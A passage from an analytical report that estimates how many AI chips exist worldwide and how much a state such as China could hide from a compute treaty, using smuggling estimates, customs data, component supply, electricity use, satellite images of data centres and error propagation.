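|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | 378,000 | 452,000 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher in chips but 47% higher in computing power, because Epoch assumes smugglers carried newer models. It thinks roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The Financial Times had described Nvidia's B200 as the most sought-after chip on the Chinese market, and the Supermicro indictment confirmed that diversions of B200s began in April 2025.

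The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are closer to one and a half independent estimates than to three. ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's figure, and Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers in 2024 and for normal sales volumes from their model. All three estimates depend on the same handful of newspaper investigations. Epoch AI also thanks Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for comments on its report. Only the list of alleged diversions, dominated by Supermicro and Megaspeed, adds much to the earlier work.

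Their shared approach could also be wrong as a whole. Grunewald and Fist put a 5% chance on that in their own model. In October 2023 they estimated a 50% chance that a concerted smuggling effort would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. Once reporters had looked into the trade, their estimate for the same year was eleven times that number. Such a large revision is a reason to be wary of Plan A's forecast of a diversion that nobody has yet tried.

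Researchers can trace far fewer chips in documents. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that uses public records to investigate illicit networks, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in the purchases of Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. At Supermicro's ratio of dollars to computing power, those shipments would be about 760 H100e, around a thousandth of Epoch AI's median of 660,000. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Nearly all of Epoch AI's figure is therefore inferred from a few large allegations and a guess about what remains unseen.

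### Where customs records place the chips

Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on news reports. Nearly all AI chips made outside China come from Taiwan, so most must cross a border before they can be used. A country's share should roughly equal what it imported plus what it made for itself, minus what it re-exported.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an estimate of this kind from October 2026, which combines customs records with data on domestic production. The shares mentioned earlier, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, come from that estimate. Ten percent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is 2 million, which is consistent with the claim that 660,000 smuggled H100e would be a third of China's total.

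That leaves about 18% for every other country, or about 7 million of today's 40 million H100e. If a tenth of those had moved on to China without appearing in the records, China's stock would be about 700,000 H100e, or nearly a fifth, larger than the estimate. Rounding adds further uncertainty, because true shares of 9.5% and 10.5% would both appear as "about 10%" but differ by 400,000 H100e.

Other national counts look different, partly because they use other units. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, projected 14.3 million accelerators in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025. That gives China almost a third as many chips as the United States, while Epoch AI's shares give it about a seventh as much computing power. Both could be right if China's chips are weaker on average than those in the United States. If its 4.6 million chips amounted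 to 2 million H100e, they would average 0.43 H100e each, which is plausible for a mix of weakened Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascends.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the computing power available to China at about 2.7 million H100e, including foreign chips that Chinese companies use through cloud services. A day later, a colleague of Zakaria's estimated China's needs from its AI workloads and got 2.8 million. The close match is not very informative because, as the colleague admits, estimating from workloads involves much more guesswork than counting chips. Zakaria sees the large uncertainty in the supply estimate as a reason for the American government to monitor cloud companies, and ChinaTalk hopes the government already has a better secret estimate.

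### Imports that nobody exported

A legal shipment should appear in both the exporter's and the importer's trade statistics. Juniewicz compared the two for servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At Supermicro's ratio, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling into China.

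But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, explains that China records the country where goods were made, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to. China reports 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. A Taiwanese server that reached China through a third country would add to that gap even if the route was legal.

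The same rules could explain part of the Malaysian gap. If a Singaporean company bought a server made in Malaysia and sold it to China, China would list an import from Malaysia with no matching Malaysian export. The rules could also hide smuggling, since China would list a server made in Taiwan as Taiwanese even if it came through Malaysia. Juniewicz says only that the data are "consistent with" smuggling, and a gap in the totals can't establish much more than that.

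The customs category covers ordinary servers as well as those with AI chips, but prices help to show which kind was shipped. Nanos and colleagues divided the value of the trade from Malaysia and Indonesia by the number of units and got an average of $350,000 to $450,000. Eight Blackwell chips alone would cost between $264,000 and $392,000 at the prices Epoch AI assumes, whereas ordinary servers cost far less. The average price rose steeply in 2026 and is now above that of servers sent to the United States.

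Nanos and colleagues value this trade at at least $11 billion in 2026. At Supermicro's ratio, that would be about 620,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025. They think even more chips reach China through the United States, so the total could be considerably higher.

SemiAnalysis also says its data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. If that figure describes whole data centres, it would equal about 1.25 million H100e with only H100s, or 1.6 to 1.8 million with only Blackwells. Adding the 620,000 for 2026 to Epoch AI's 660,000 gives 1.28 million, so the two accounts are compatible. But SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data behind the 1.5 gigawatts to subscribers, and outsiders cannot check it as they can trade statistics.

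The leak seems to have been a fairly steady share of world shipments. Epoch AI's medians come to about 3% of the computing power shipped in 2024 and between 3% and 4% in 2025. The $11 billion in chips for 2026 would be about 3% of the 19 million H100e that the sales trend implies for the first three quarters. The 2026 figure deserves some weight because it comes from customs data instead of press reports about smugglers. Each of the three percentages could easily be off by a factor of two.

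### Seizures and testimony in 2026

Officials have intercepted very little of this trade. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports the seizure in June of 72 servers worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars, which would have held 576 chips at the usual eight per server. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another seizure in October, the year after Malaysia, under pressure from the United States, introduced permits for shipping American AI chips. The October shipment was worth about 0.1% of the $11 billion trade that SemiAnalysis describes.

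Investigators can reconstruct sales long after the chips have gone, so a low rate of interception doesn't mean a low rate of detection. Under a treaty, inspectors would learn this way how many chips a state had failed to declare, but they would not get the chips back.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips in them. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first acknowledgement that the company's advanced chips had reached China through smuggling. Huang also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

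Both statements can be true, and if they are, inspectors may not be able to trace every chip through company records. Nvidia could hold accurate records of every sale and still not know where some of the chips are, because buyers may have passed them on. Grunewald and Fist found that American chip companies often don't know the final destination of their products and have little legal incentive to find out.

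The flow may already be changing. Nanos and colleagues cite a South Korean report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. If the 2026 trade figures then fall, analysts will have better evidence of how much of that trade involved AI chips.

### From export controls to a treaty

Enforcement of export controls has been weak, so a leak of 3% under them could overstate what a state could hide from a treaty. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau spent about $55 million on enforcement in 2024. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers who sold 100,000 chips a year would earn a gross profit of about $900 million, sixteen times what the bureau spent. The bureau had one officer to cover all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments also reportedly limited its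 investigations inside China, whereas inspectors under a treaty would have much better access.

An agreement that required all AI chips to sit in monitored sites would also reduce demand for smuggled chips. Most of the smugglers' many customers are companies that want chips for ordinary business, and they would have much less use for chips they could not openly switch on.

Other differences point the opposite way. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is legal inside China. Sellers could therefore advertise, and importers had no obvious reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs. Much of the best evidence exists because nobody inside China needed to conceal the trade. A government cheating on a treaty would not let dealers post photographs of its undeclared chips. It would also control the Chinese half of the trade statistics. Inspectors could still use Taiwanese and Malaysian export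 records, but if China stopped publishing its import figures, they could no longer make the comparison that revealed the Malaysian gap.

The 25% detection rate would not apply to a state project either. It is based on tax evaders and fraudulent companies, who have to hide from their own government. A state project would have its government's help, including the power to punish anyone who talked. But foreign intelligence agencies would probably try much harder to find a secret AI project than they have tried to find a few thousand smuggled servers. Nobody has the data to estimate the rate in that case, and it could be above 80% or below 10%.

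Smuggling figures also leave out chips that a state bought legally and then failed to declare. China imported H20s worth almost $18 billion, or about 220,000 H100e, before the United States restricted them in April 2025. Smuggled chips would be easier to leave undeclared than legal imports, since the seller's records show a buyer in another country.

China could, however, include smuggled chips in its baseline declaration, because the smugglers broke American law, not the treaty. The current owners might resist for fear of American penalties or of losing the chips, so negotiators would have good reason to offer an amnesty for any chips declared by a fixed date. Even then, inspectors would have trouble judging whether the declaration was complete. If China declared 300,000 H100e smuggled before 2026, the figure would fall within Epoch AI's interval, and inspectors could not refute it from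 public evidence even if China had left out another 360,000.

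## Whether components, electricity and satellite images can check the count

A chip missing from sales records still had to be made, and it needs power and cooling to run. Analysts can therefore look for signs of AI chips in the output of parts factories, in electricity use, and in satellite images of data centres. This evidence would help most where sales records are worst, mainly in China, but much of it depends on the same sales estimates it is supposed to check.

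### How scarce parts limit the number of chips

An AI chip begins as a die on a silicon wafer. TSMC then joins the die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory using a form of advanced packaging called CoWoS, which also takes place on wafers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* covers how much of each input Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in 2024 and 2025. For a chip with one die, the conversion from wafers is:

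chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

The die yield is the fraction of dies that work, and the packaging yield is the fraction that survive being joined to their memory. Epoch AI puts die yields at 50% to 85% for the most advanced processes, and packaging yields at 95% to 99% for the older version of CoWoS.

An H100's die measures about 814 square millimetres, so roughly 60 whole dies fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. Ten thousand wafers hold about 600,000 dies. If 70% work and 97% of those survive packaging, they yield about 407,000 H100s. The lowest yields would give 285,000 and the highest 505,000. A Blackwell needs two dies, so the same wafers would make about half as many.

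Wafer production would give only a loose upper limit on the number of AI chips, even if yields were known exactly, because most wafers go into phones and ordinary computers. The four designers took only about 10% of the advanced wafers made in 2025. An error of 1% in that year's output would be about 38,000 wafers, enough for 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's count of one class of TSMC wafer differs from SemiAnalysis's by 4% to 13%, depending on the quarter.

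Packaging and memory are much better ceilings because AI chips use nearly all of the supply.

| Input | Approximate world supply in 2025 | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 3.8 million | 10% |
| CoWoS packaging wafers | 640,000 | 87% |
| High-bandwidth memory | $35 billion | 90% |

The world's stock grew by about 13 million H100e in 2025, nearly all from these four companies. If somebody had made similar chips with the remaining 10% of the memory, they would have added about 1.4 million H100e, or 7% of the stock at the end of that year. The leftover packaging would have been enough for about 1.9 million, but these chips need both, so memory would have set the limit.

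This ceiling is approximate. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, or about 115 per H100e, while an H100 has 80. A manufacturer that put less memory on each chip could have got more computing power from the same supply. The supply figure is also an estimate. The memory maker Micron put the 2025 market at $35 billion, and Goldman Sachs put it at $36 billion. Even this small difference would buy enough memory for roughly 400,000 H100e, at the rate the four designers used it. That is 1% of today's world stock, and about as much as some people think a state could hide.

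The scarcest input also changes. The four designers used 98% of the packaging supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, leaving almost none for unrecorded chips. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and the designers' share fell to about 85%. Memory became scarcer as Blackwells replaced Hoppers, and by the last quarter of 2025 the four designers used 97% of it. An inspector would have to track both inputs and use whichever was tighter.

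### A check that borrows its chip counts

Epoch AI calculates how many parts the designers used by multiplying its own chip-sales estimates by the number of parts in each chip. It acknowledges in its *FAQ* that any error in the sales estimates carries through to the result. If the sales estimates left out a million chips, the calculation would also leave out their memory, which would then be counted as leftover supply. That leftover supply already includes chips from Meta and Microsoft, idle capacity, suppliers' inventories and modelling error, so the omission might go unnoticed.

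Comparing the chip count with component supply is better at catching overcounts than undercounts. If the sales model had counted far too many chips, making them would have required more parts than the world produced. Epoch AI puts the chance that its estimated chips for 2025 required more than the available supply at about 0% for packaging and 5% for memory. A large overcount is therefore unlikely, but the estimate could still be 10% too high without exceeding the supply of parts.

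Other analysts' figures for packaging provide a more independent test. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while the bank JP Morgan estimated 192,000. For AMD in 2025, Epoch AI has 55,000 and JP Morgan has 52,000. The gap is wider for Google in 2025, with 81,000 from Epoch AI and 96,000 from JP Morgan. JP Morgan's figure covers everything Broadcom ordered, so it may include Meta's chips. If it covers only TPUs, Google could have received almost a fifth more of them than Epoch AI estimates. Global Semi Research's estimate of 80,000 is close to Epoch AI's, but nobody outside these firms can tell whether they asked the same people.

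Nvidia's accounts provided a better test. When the United States blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of stock, which it valued at production cost. Epoch AI divided that by its estimate of the cost of making an H20 and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Separate reports of the number of unsold H20s gave the same range. The match supports the cost estimates, but only for this chip.

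A count based on components also includes chips that companies have made but not sold. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably intended for China. That stock equals about 700,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China by then.

### The memory that reached China

Huawei can have dies made and packaged in China, so TSMC's packaging capacity does not limit its output. Epoch AI's component data do not cover Huawei or Cambricon. Memory is a more useful limit because China still produces little of it.

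In the last quarter of 2024, just before American restrictions on memory exports took effect, about $2.65 billion of high-bandwidth memory went somewhere other than the four designers. Epoch AI connects this with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent Chinese companies about 7 million stacks in December, worth perhaps $1.3 to $1.7 billion. In the next quarter, the amount that went elsewhere fell to about $940 million.

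An inspector who had seen only the percentages might have missed the stockpile. The unexplained share was 36% in that quarter, and it had been between 32% and 36% all year. The dollar amount, however, rose by about $1 billion because the whole market was growing. The inspector would have needed the reports about Samsung to interpret that increase.

Huawei's 910B uses four memory stacks, so 7 million stacks would be enough for about 1.75 million chips, or 600,000 H100e. That is more than Epoch AI thinks Huawei made in 2025. If inspectors knew how much memory had entered China, they could work out the maximum number of chips Huawei could have built with it. They would still have to find out how many it did build, and how many stacks were still in storage when the agreement began.

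The limit will rise as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its usable domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia, but the amount would be a concern for a treaty, since it would be roughly 7% of the world's output if Nvidia keeps its present share. Inspectors would have to watch shipments of memory as well as chips.

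### What electricity use can rule out

A chip's rated power is the most it can draw when fully busy. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents its older database of chip clusters, gives a formula for the whole facility that comes to this for H100s in a modern AI data centre:

facility power = number of chips × rated power × 1.82 × 1.14

The factor of 1.82 covers ordinary processors, storage and network switches, and the factor of 1.14 covers cooling and electrical losses. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 500,000 of them draw 350 megawatts by themselves. The rest of the equipment raises the total to 637 megawatts, and cooling and electrical losses raise it to about 726 megawatts, or 0.7 gigawatts.

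The multipliers are debatable. For Nvidia's Blackwell racks, Epoch AI uses 1.53 for parts inside the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and 1.4 for cooling and losses, which multiply to 2.44. Applied to the same 500,000 H100s, that gives 0.85 gigawatts. The increase comes from the multiplier for cooling and losses. The one used for H100s, 1.14, was an average over a year, whereas 1.4 is for a facility at peak demand, such as on a hot day when cooling uses the most power.

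Newer chips need less power per H100e because their speed has risen faster than their power use. The table shows IT power (the power for computing equipment, without cooling) divided by computing capacity at several large sites. The American figures come from Epoch AI and the Chinese ones from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a page about a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The first row is an H100's 700 watts multiplied by 1.82.

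| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100e | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers, from ratings | Nvidia H100 | – | – | 1,270 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Nvidia | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 810 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 850 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium2 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,270 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2,100 |

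Half a million H100e would need about 640 megawatts of IT power if the chips were H100s, a little over 400 megawatts at the ratio for the two Nvidia sites, and more than a gigawatt if they were Ascends. A state that hid only its own Ascends would have to hide about two and a half times as much electricity as one that hid smuggled Blackwells. These ratios are rough because Epoch AI often has to infer which chips a building contains.

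A hidden stock of chips would be hard to find in national electricity figures. If China hid 400,000 H100e of Ascend chips and ran them constantly, at 2,100 watts per H100e and a further 40% for cooling, they would use about 10 terawatt-hours a year, out of the roughly 10,000 that China consumes. Data centres account for 1.68% of China's electricity use, according to The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The hidden chips would raise that to about 1.78%, and Blackwells of equal computing power would raise it by less than half as much.

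Estimates of a country's data-centre electricity use are too imprecise to reveal hidden AI chips. Even for the United States, where operators disclose more, the Uptime Institute (2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study whose upper estimate for 2025 is about 50% above its lower one. For 2028, the gap is nearly 80%. AI also accounts for only part of the total. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware* reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI servers will use 31% of data-centre electricity in 2026.

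Estimates of AI's worldwide electricity use are no better as a check. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It calculates this by multiplying chip sales by rated power, so the result can't test the sales figures. Gartner's forecast works out at an average of 20 gigawatts over 2026, which is close to Epoch AI's figure if data centres draw their typical 60% to 80% of capacity. But Gartner leaves out cooling and includes many chips sold after 2025. Comparing the two would reveal a threefold error in the number of chips, but not a 10% error.

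Electricity is more informative about a single building. A site with a 100-megawatt connection and no generators of its own cannot run a gigawatt of chips. Inspectors could use that limit to estimate the maximum number of undeclared chips running in a declared data centre. Chips in storage draw no power, so metering electricity can't show how many chips a state owns.

### Sizing a data centre from above

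Epoch AI estimates the IT power of large data centres by counting the cooling equipment in satellite images:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI gets the capacity per unit from the type of machine, its floor space, and the number and size of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. It then divides the site's power by the power each chip needs. When it doesn't know which chips are inside, it assumes they are the ones the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

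Epoch AI estimated the cooling capacity of one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, at 210.5 megawatts, based on its seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A permit filed with the local authorities implied about 212 megawatts, but such permits are usually unavailable. The true capacity could in theory be half or double the estimate, depending on how the owner runs the equipment, but Epoch AI has not seen an error that large. It expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts would probably have between 71 and 140.

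That confidence should be slightly lower, because Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit some of the same cases it uses to measure the error. Larger mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which it rejected as absurd for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. The Trainium2 estimate was too high despite good images of two Amazon sites, because part of the error came from guessing how many chips were elsewhere.

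The power estimate is fairly independent of sales, unlike the conversion from power to chips. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, which would support about 19 million H100e at Abilene's ratio, or 12 million at the ratio for H100s. Either figure gives a minimum for the world total, well below the working figure of 40 million. That minimum would be lower if many of the racks were empty.

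### How much of the world's stock has a known address

Researchers have been much slower to locate chips than to count them from company accounts. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) listed some 500 systems but captured only about 10% to 20% of the world's total. In November 2025 Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a database based on satellite images and permits. It began with 13 American sites that held about 2.5 million H100e, or 15% of the world's stock.

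Coverage then rose quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports 44% coverage across 86 sites in September 2026. By 3 December the database covered about 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The ten sites added since September raised coverage by only two percentage points because companies were also installing chips elsewhere.

Epoch AI has therefore not located about half of the world's AI computing power, though the unlocated share could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Most of the unlocated chips are surely in ordinary commercial data centres whose owners could show them on request, but an outsider cannot distinguish them from a hidden stock. These percentages are also shares of Epoch AI's own total for chip sales, so an error in that total would make them wrong too.

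The missing half skews toward smaller sites. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the database generally includes only sites that will reach about 100 megawatts of IT power, with a lower threshold outside the United States. A 100-megawatt site could hold Blackwells equivalent to about 120,000 H100e, or Ascends equivalent to 48,000. Given today's stock, Plan A's median for a covert Chinese project is 200,000 to 300,000 H100e. If the chips were Blackwells, they would fit into three 100-megawatt sites or thirty 10-megawatt sites.

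### The Horinger campus

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied the satellite method to one of China's largest AI data centres. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few or no cooling towers, so they probably hold ordinary servers. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

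The images also gave clues about which buildings were running. One building had water vapour above a cooling tower. Other images showed coloured smears around the fans, which appear when the blades move between the satellite's recordings of each colour. By August 2026 three of the four buildings seemed to be operating. The fourth showed no sign of activity, and a local government notice suggested that it was not finished until September.

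Epoch AI could not convert the campus's power capacity into a chip count from satellite images alone. According to published reports, about 76% of the racks in the wider Horinger area are occupied, so Epoch AI cut the campus's capacity by about a quarter. Leaving out the idle building brought the total down to 170 megawatts. It then used its estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside, assuming that chips began operating four months after sale. It estimated that the campus held 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

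The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom, even though the site's owner, location and construction history are all public. If the racks at Huawei's buildings were full, the central estimate would rise to about 107,000. The 76% figure is a problem for a treaty because the evidence for it comes from inside the country whose declaration the inspectors would be checking.

Horinger does offer some evidence about Huawei's disputed sales. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data-centre hubs and think that only two other sites they reviewed, one of them Huawei's own campus at Wuhu, are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If Wuhu also holds 81,000 H100e, the two campuses would together use more than 200,000 Ascends, as many as the US Commerce Department estimated Huawei would make in 2025. This wouldn't refute the department's estimate, since Huawei also sold chips in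 2024 and early 2026. But a few more campuses like these would make that low figure hard to believe, and inspectors could look for them without asking Huawei for information.

The three sites would together hold about 250,000 H100e. China has perhaps 4 million, if its share of the world's stock is still a tenth. So the largest sites that Cottier and Bye identified hold only about 6% of China's computing power, whereas Colossus 2 and Abilene hold about 7% of the American total. An inspector who knew about every giant data centre in China would still not know where most of its chips were.

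### Finding a building that nobody declared

Of these methods, only satellite images could lead inspectors to an undeclared site. Component records can show that the world made more chips than governments declared, and so put an upper limit on the number missing, but they don't show where the chips went. Electricity records might help if inspectors already suspected a particular district and could see its grid data.

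Finding a data centre in satellite images usually requires some idea of where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that images are good for following construction at known sites but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Many data centres look like warehouses from above. Epoch AI's own discoveries mostly fit this conclusion. The New York Times alerted it to Amazon's buildings in Mississippi, and it recognised them because it had already studied Amazon's site in Indiana. It came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio by accident while looking for one of Meta's, but these were in a business park where anyone would expect data centres.

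When analysts do know where to look, they can use images to catch false statements. In April 2025, the company building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. Images taken less than three weeks earlier showed that part of the foundation had not been laid, and the steel seems to have been nearly finished only in August. In Memphis, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre, which had permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

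A large new site would also be visible long before it began operating. At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building went into operation in June 2025. A government that watched China regularly would have had twenty months to notice and ask questions. The Federation notes that smaller data centres are often put in existing factories or office buildings, and a state that hid a few thousand chips this way would give no such warning.

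Thermal images might narrow this gap. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a satellite that can distinguish warm areas about 3.5 metres across, which should be enough to show heat from a data centre's roof or chillers. The Federation recommends research on thermal imaging but has not tested it. A warm roof would show only that something inside was using power, so inspectors would still have to rule out ordinary servers, industrial machinery and other sources of heat.

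## How the errors combine, and what one state's margin is

Sales records, component supplies, electricity use and satellite images all leave some error in the count of AI chips. If the world total could be wrong by 3 million H100e, it does not follow that one state could be hiding 3 million. Errors for different chips do not always add together, and most of the error in the world total concerns chips that the suspected state never had.

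### Independent and shared errors

Suppose an analyst's count of one type of chip could be off by 3 units and the count of another by 4. If the same mistake causes both errors, they go in the same direction, and the total could be off by 7. If the errors are unrelated, one count will often be too high when the other is too low, so the errors partly cancel and the likely error in the total is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

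For any two errors a and b, the general rule is:

combined error = √(a² + b² + 2rab)

Here r is the correlation between the errors. It is 1 if they always move together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they always move in opposite directions. The rule is exact for standard errors, which measure the typical size of an error. It is only approximate for 90% intervals, and less accurate still for chip estimates, because their upper tails are usually longer than their lower ones.

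The value of r makes a large difference even within Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI's January table has 43 rows for Nvidia up to September 2025, one for each chip type in each quarter, totaling 10.7 million H100e. The errors below are calculations from the intervals in those rows, not Epoch AI's own results.

| How the errors behave | Error in Nvidia's total | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in every row | ±0.5 million H100e | 4% |
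| Shared across quarters for each chip, independent between chips | ±1.0 million H100e | 9% |
| Shared across all rows | ±1.8 million H100e | 17% |

The first row is too optimistic. Epoch AI uses the same B200 price range for every quarter, so if the range is too high in one quarter, it is probably too high in the next. Huang's figures for Hopper and Blackwell sales also implied that the model's estimate of capacity was about 7% too low. A miss of that size would be surprising if the true error were 4%, but not if it were 9%.

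Other errors partly offset each other. Since Epoch AI knows Nvidia's total revenue fairly precisely, any revenue it wrongly assigns to Hopper is missing from Blackwell. Moving $1 billion of revenue from Hoppers, at $27,000 each, to Blackwells, at $39,000 each, would remove about 37,000 Hoppers from the estimate and add about 26,000 Blackwells. But the total computing power would rise by nearly 30,000 H100e, because each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e.

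### The error in the world total

The same method works for all six designers. The table covers chips sold by the end of 2025, in millions of H100e. The January table's data for Nvidia and Google end early in the last quarter of 2025, so the totals for Nvidia, Google and AMD use that quarter's shipment figures from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

| Designer | Sold by end of 2025 | Assumed 90% error |
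|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13.6 | ±2.0 |
| Google | 3.8 | ±0.7 |
| AMD | 1.2 | ±0.3 |
| Amazon | 1.0 | ±0.15 |
| Huawei | 0.7 | ±0.14 |
| Cambricon | 0.04 | ±0.01 |
| Total, if the errors are independent | about 20 | ±2.2 (11%) |
| Total, if the errors are fully shared | about 20 | ±3.3 (16%) |

The assumed error for Nvidia is 15%, which is close to the width of the ranges in its largest rows and to the size of the Blackwell miss. Google's comes from Epoch AI's published interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. Amazon's is 10% for the ambiguities in its disclosure, plus a little more for its older chips. Huawei's is the sum of Epoch AI's errors for 2024 and 2025, though other analysts' figures for 2025 differ by more than that.

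If the errors are independent, most of the total error comes from Nvidia's count, and perfect counts of the other five designers' chips would reduce the total only from 2.2 to 2.0 million. If the errors are shared, perfect counts of those chips would reduce it from 3.3 to 2.0 million, so better data on the smaller designers would be much more useful than in the independent case.

The truth is probably in between, because the estimates share several sources. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis for the prices of Nvidia's chips and racks, the growth of Trainium production, and the number of Ascend chips. It uses the bank HSBC for the price of a Blackwell rack and as evidence of Google's share of Broadcom's sales. A mistake by either firm could affect the estimates for two or more designers.

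The price of high-bandwidth memory is another shared input, since it affects the estimated prices of both TPUs and Nvidia's newer chips. Epoch AI puts it at $10 to $20 per gigabyte. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200, which adds about $6,000 to its price if memory costs $15 per gigabyte and Nvidia earns its usual margin. At $20, it would add $8,000. The $2,000 difference is only about 5% of the chip's price, but underestimating the memory price would make the counts of both B300s and TPUs too high.

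Analysts can also introduce shared errors, because the same small team at Epoch AI chooses most of the ranges. If it tends to make them too narrow, it will probably do so for every designer. Adding more rows of data also doesn't average out errors that go in only one direction, such as leaving out the smaller designers or ignoring retired chips.

Two of Epoch AI's largest corrections in 2026 happened to go in opposite directions. In the revised figures through October 2025, the January correction to the TPU estimate added about 0.8 million H100e, and the later correction to the Trainium2 estimate removed about 0.7 million. Together they changed the world total by only about 0.1 million.

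### Whose chips the error concerns

An error of 15% in a world total of 20 million H100e is 3 million. China had roughly 1.9 million at the end of 2025, including the median estimate of smuggled chips. The error is probably larger than China's entire stock, so treating all of it as hidden Chinese chips would overstate how many China could be hiding.

Most of the uncertainty is about American companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone has about 5 million H100e, including Nvidia chips. Chinese customers own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

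Epoch AI's interval for Google's TPUs is 1.4 million H100e wide, about three-quarters of China's stock. An error in the TPU estimate would affect China's margin only if some of those TPUs had gone from Google to China.

A mistake in the estimated price of chips sold to China changes the estimate of China's total. Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million H20s, or 224,000 H100e. If the true price was 15% below Epoch AI's estimate, Nvidia sold about 18% more H20s than estimated, which would add 40,000 H100e to China's stock. The same mistake across all of Nvidia's chips would add 2.4 million H100e to the world total.

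The world total could also be exactly right while the estimate for China was badly wrong, for example if analysts believed 500,000 H100e were in Malaysia when they were in China.

Chinese inspectors would have more reason to worry about the error in the world total, because the United States holds so many of the chips. If it held 72% of the 20 million H100e, an error of 11% to 16% in its share would be 1.6 to 2.3 million H100e. Public estimates would give China little protection against a false American declaration, so China would need the companies' own records.

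### A national balance for China

Inspectors who want to know what one state could hide should therefore add up the chips that reached that state:

undeclared chips = recorded imports + domestic output + unrecorded inflow − retired chips − declared chips

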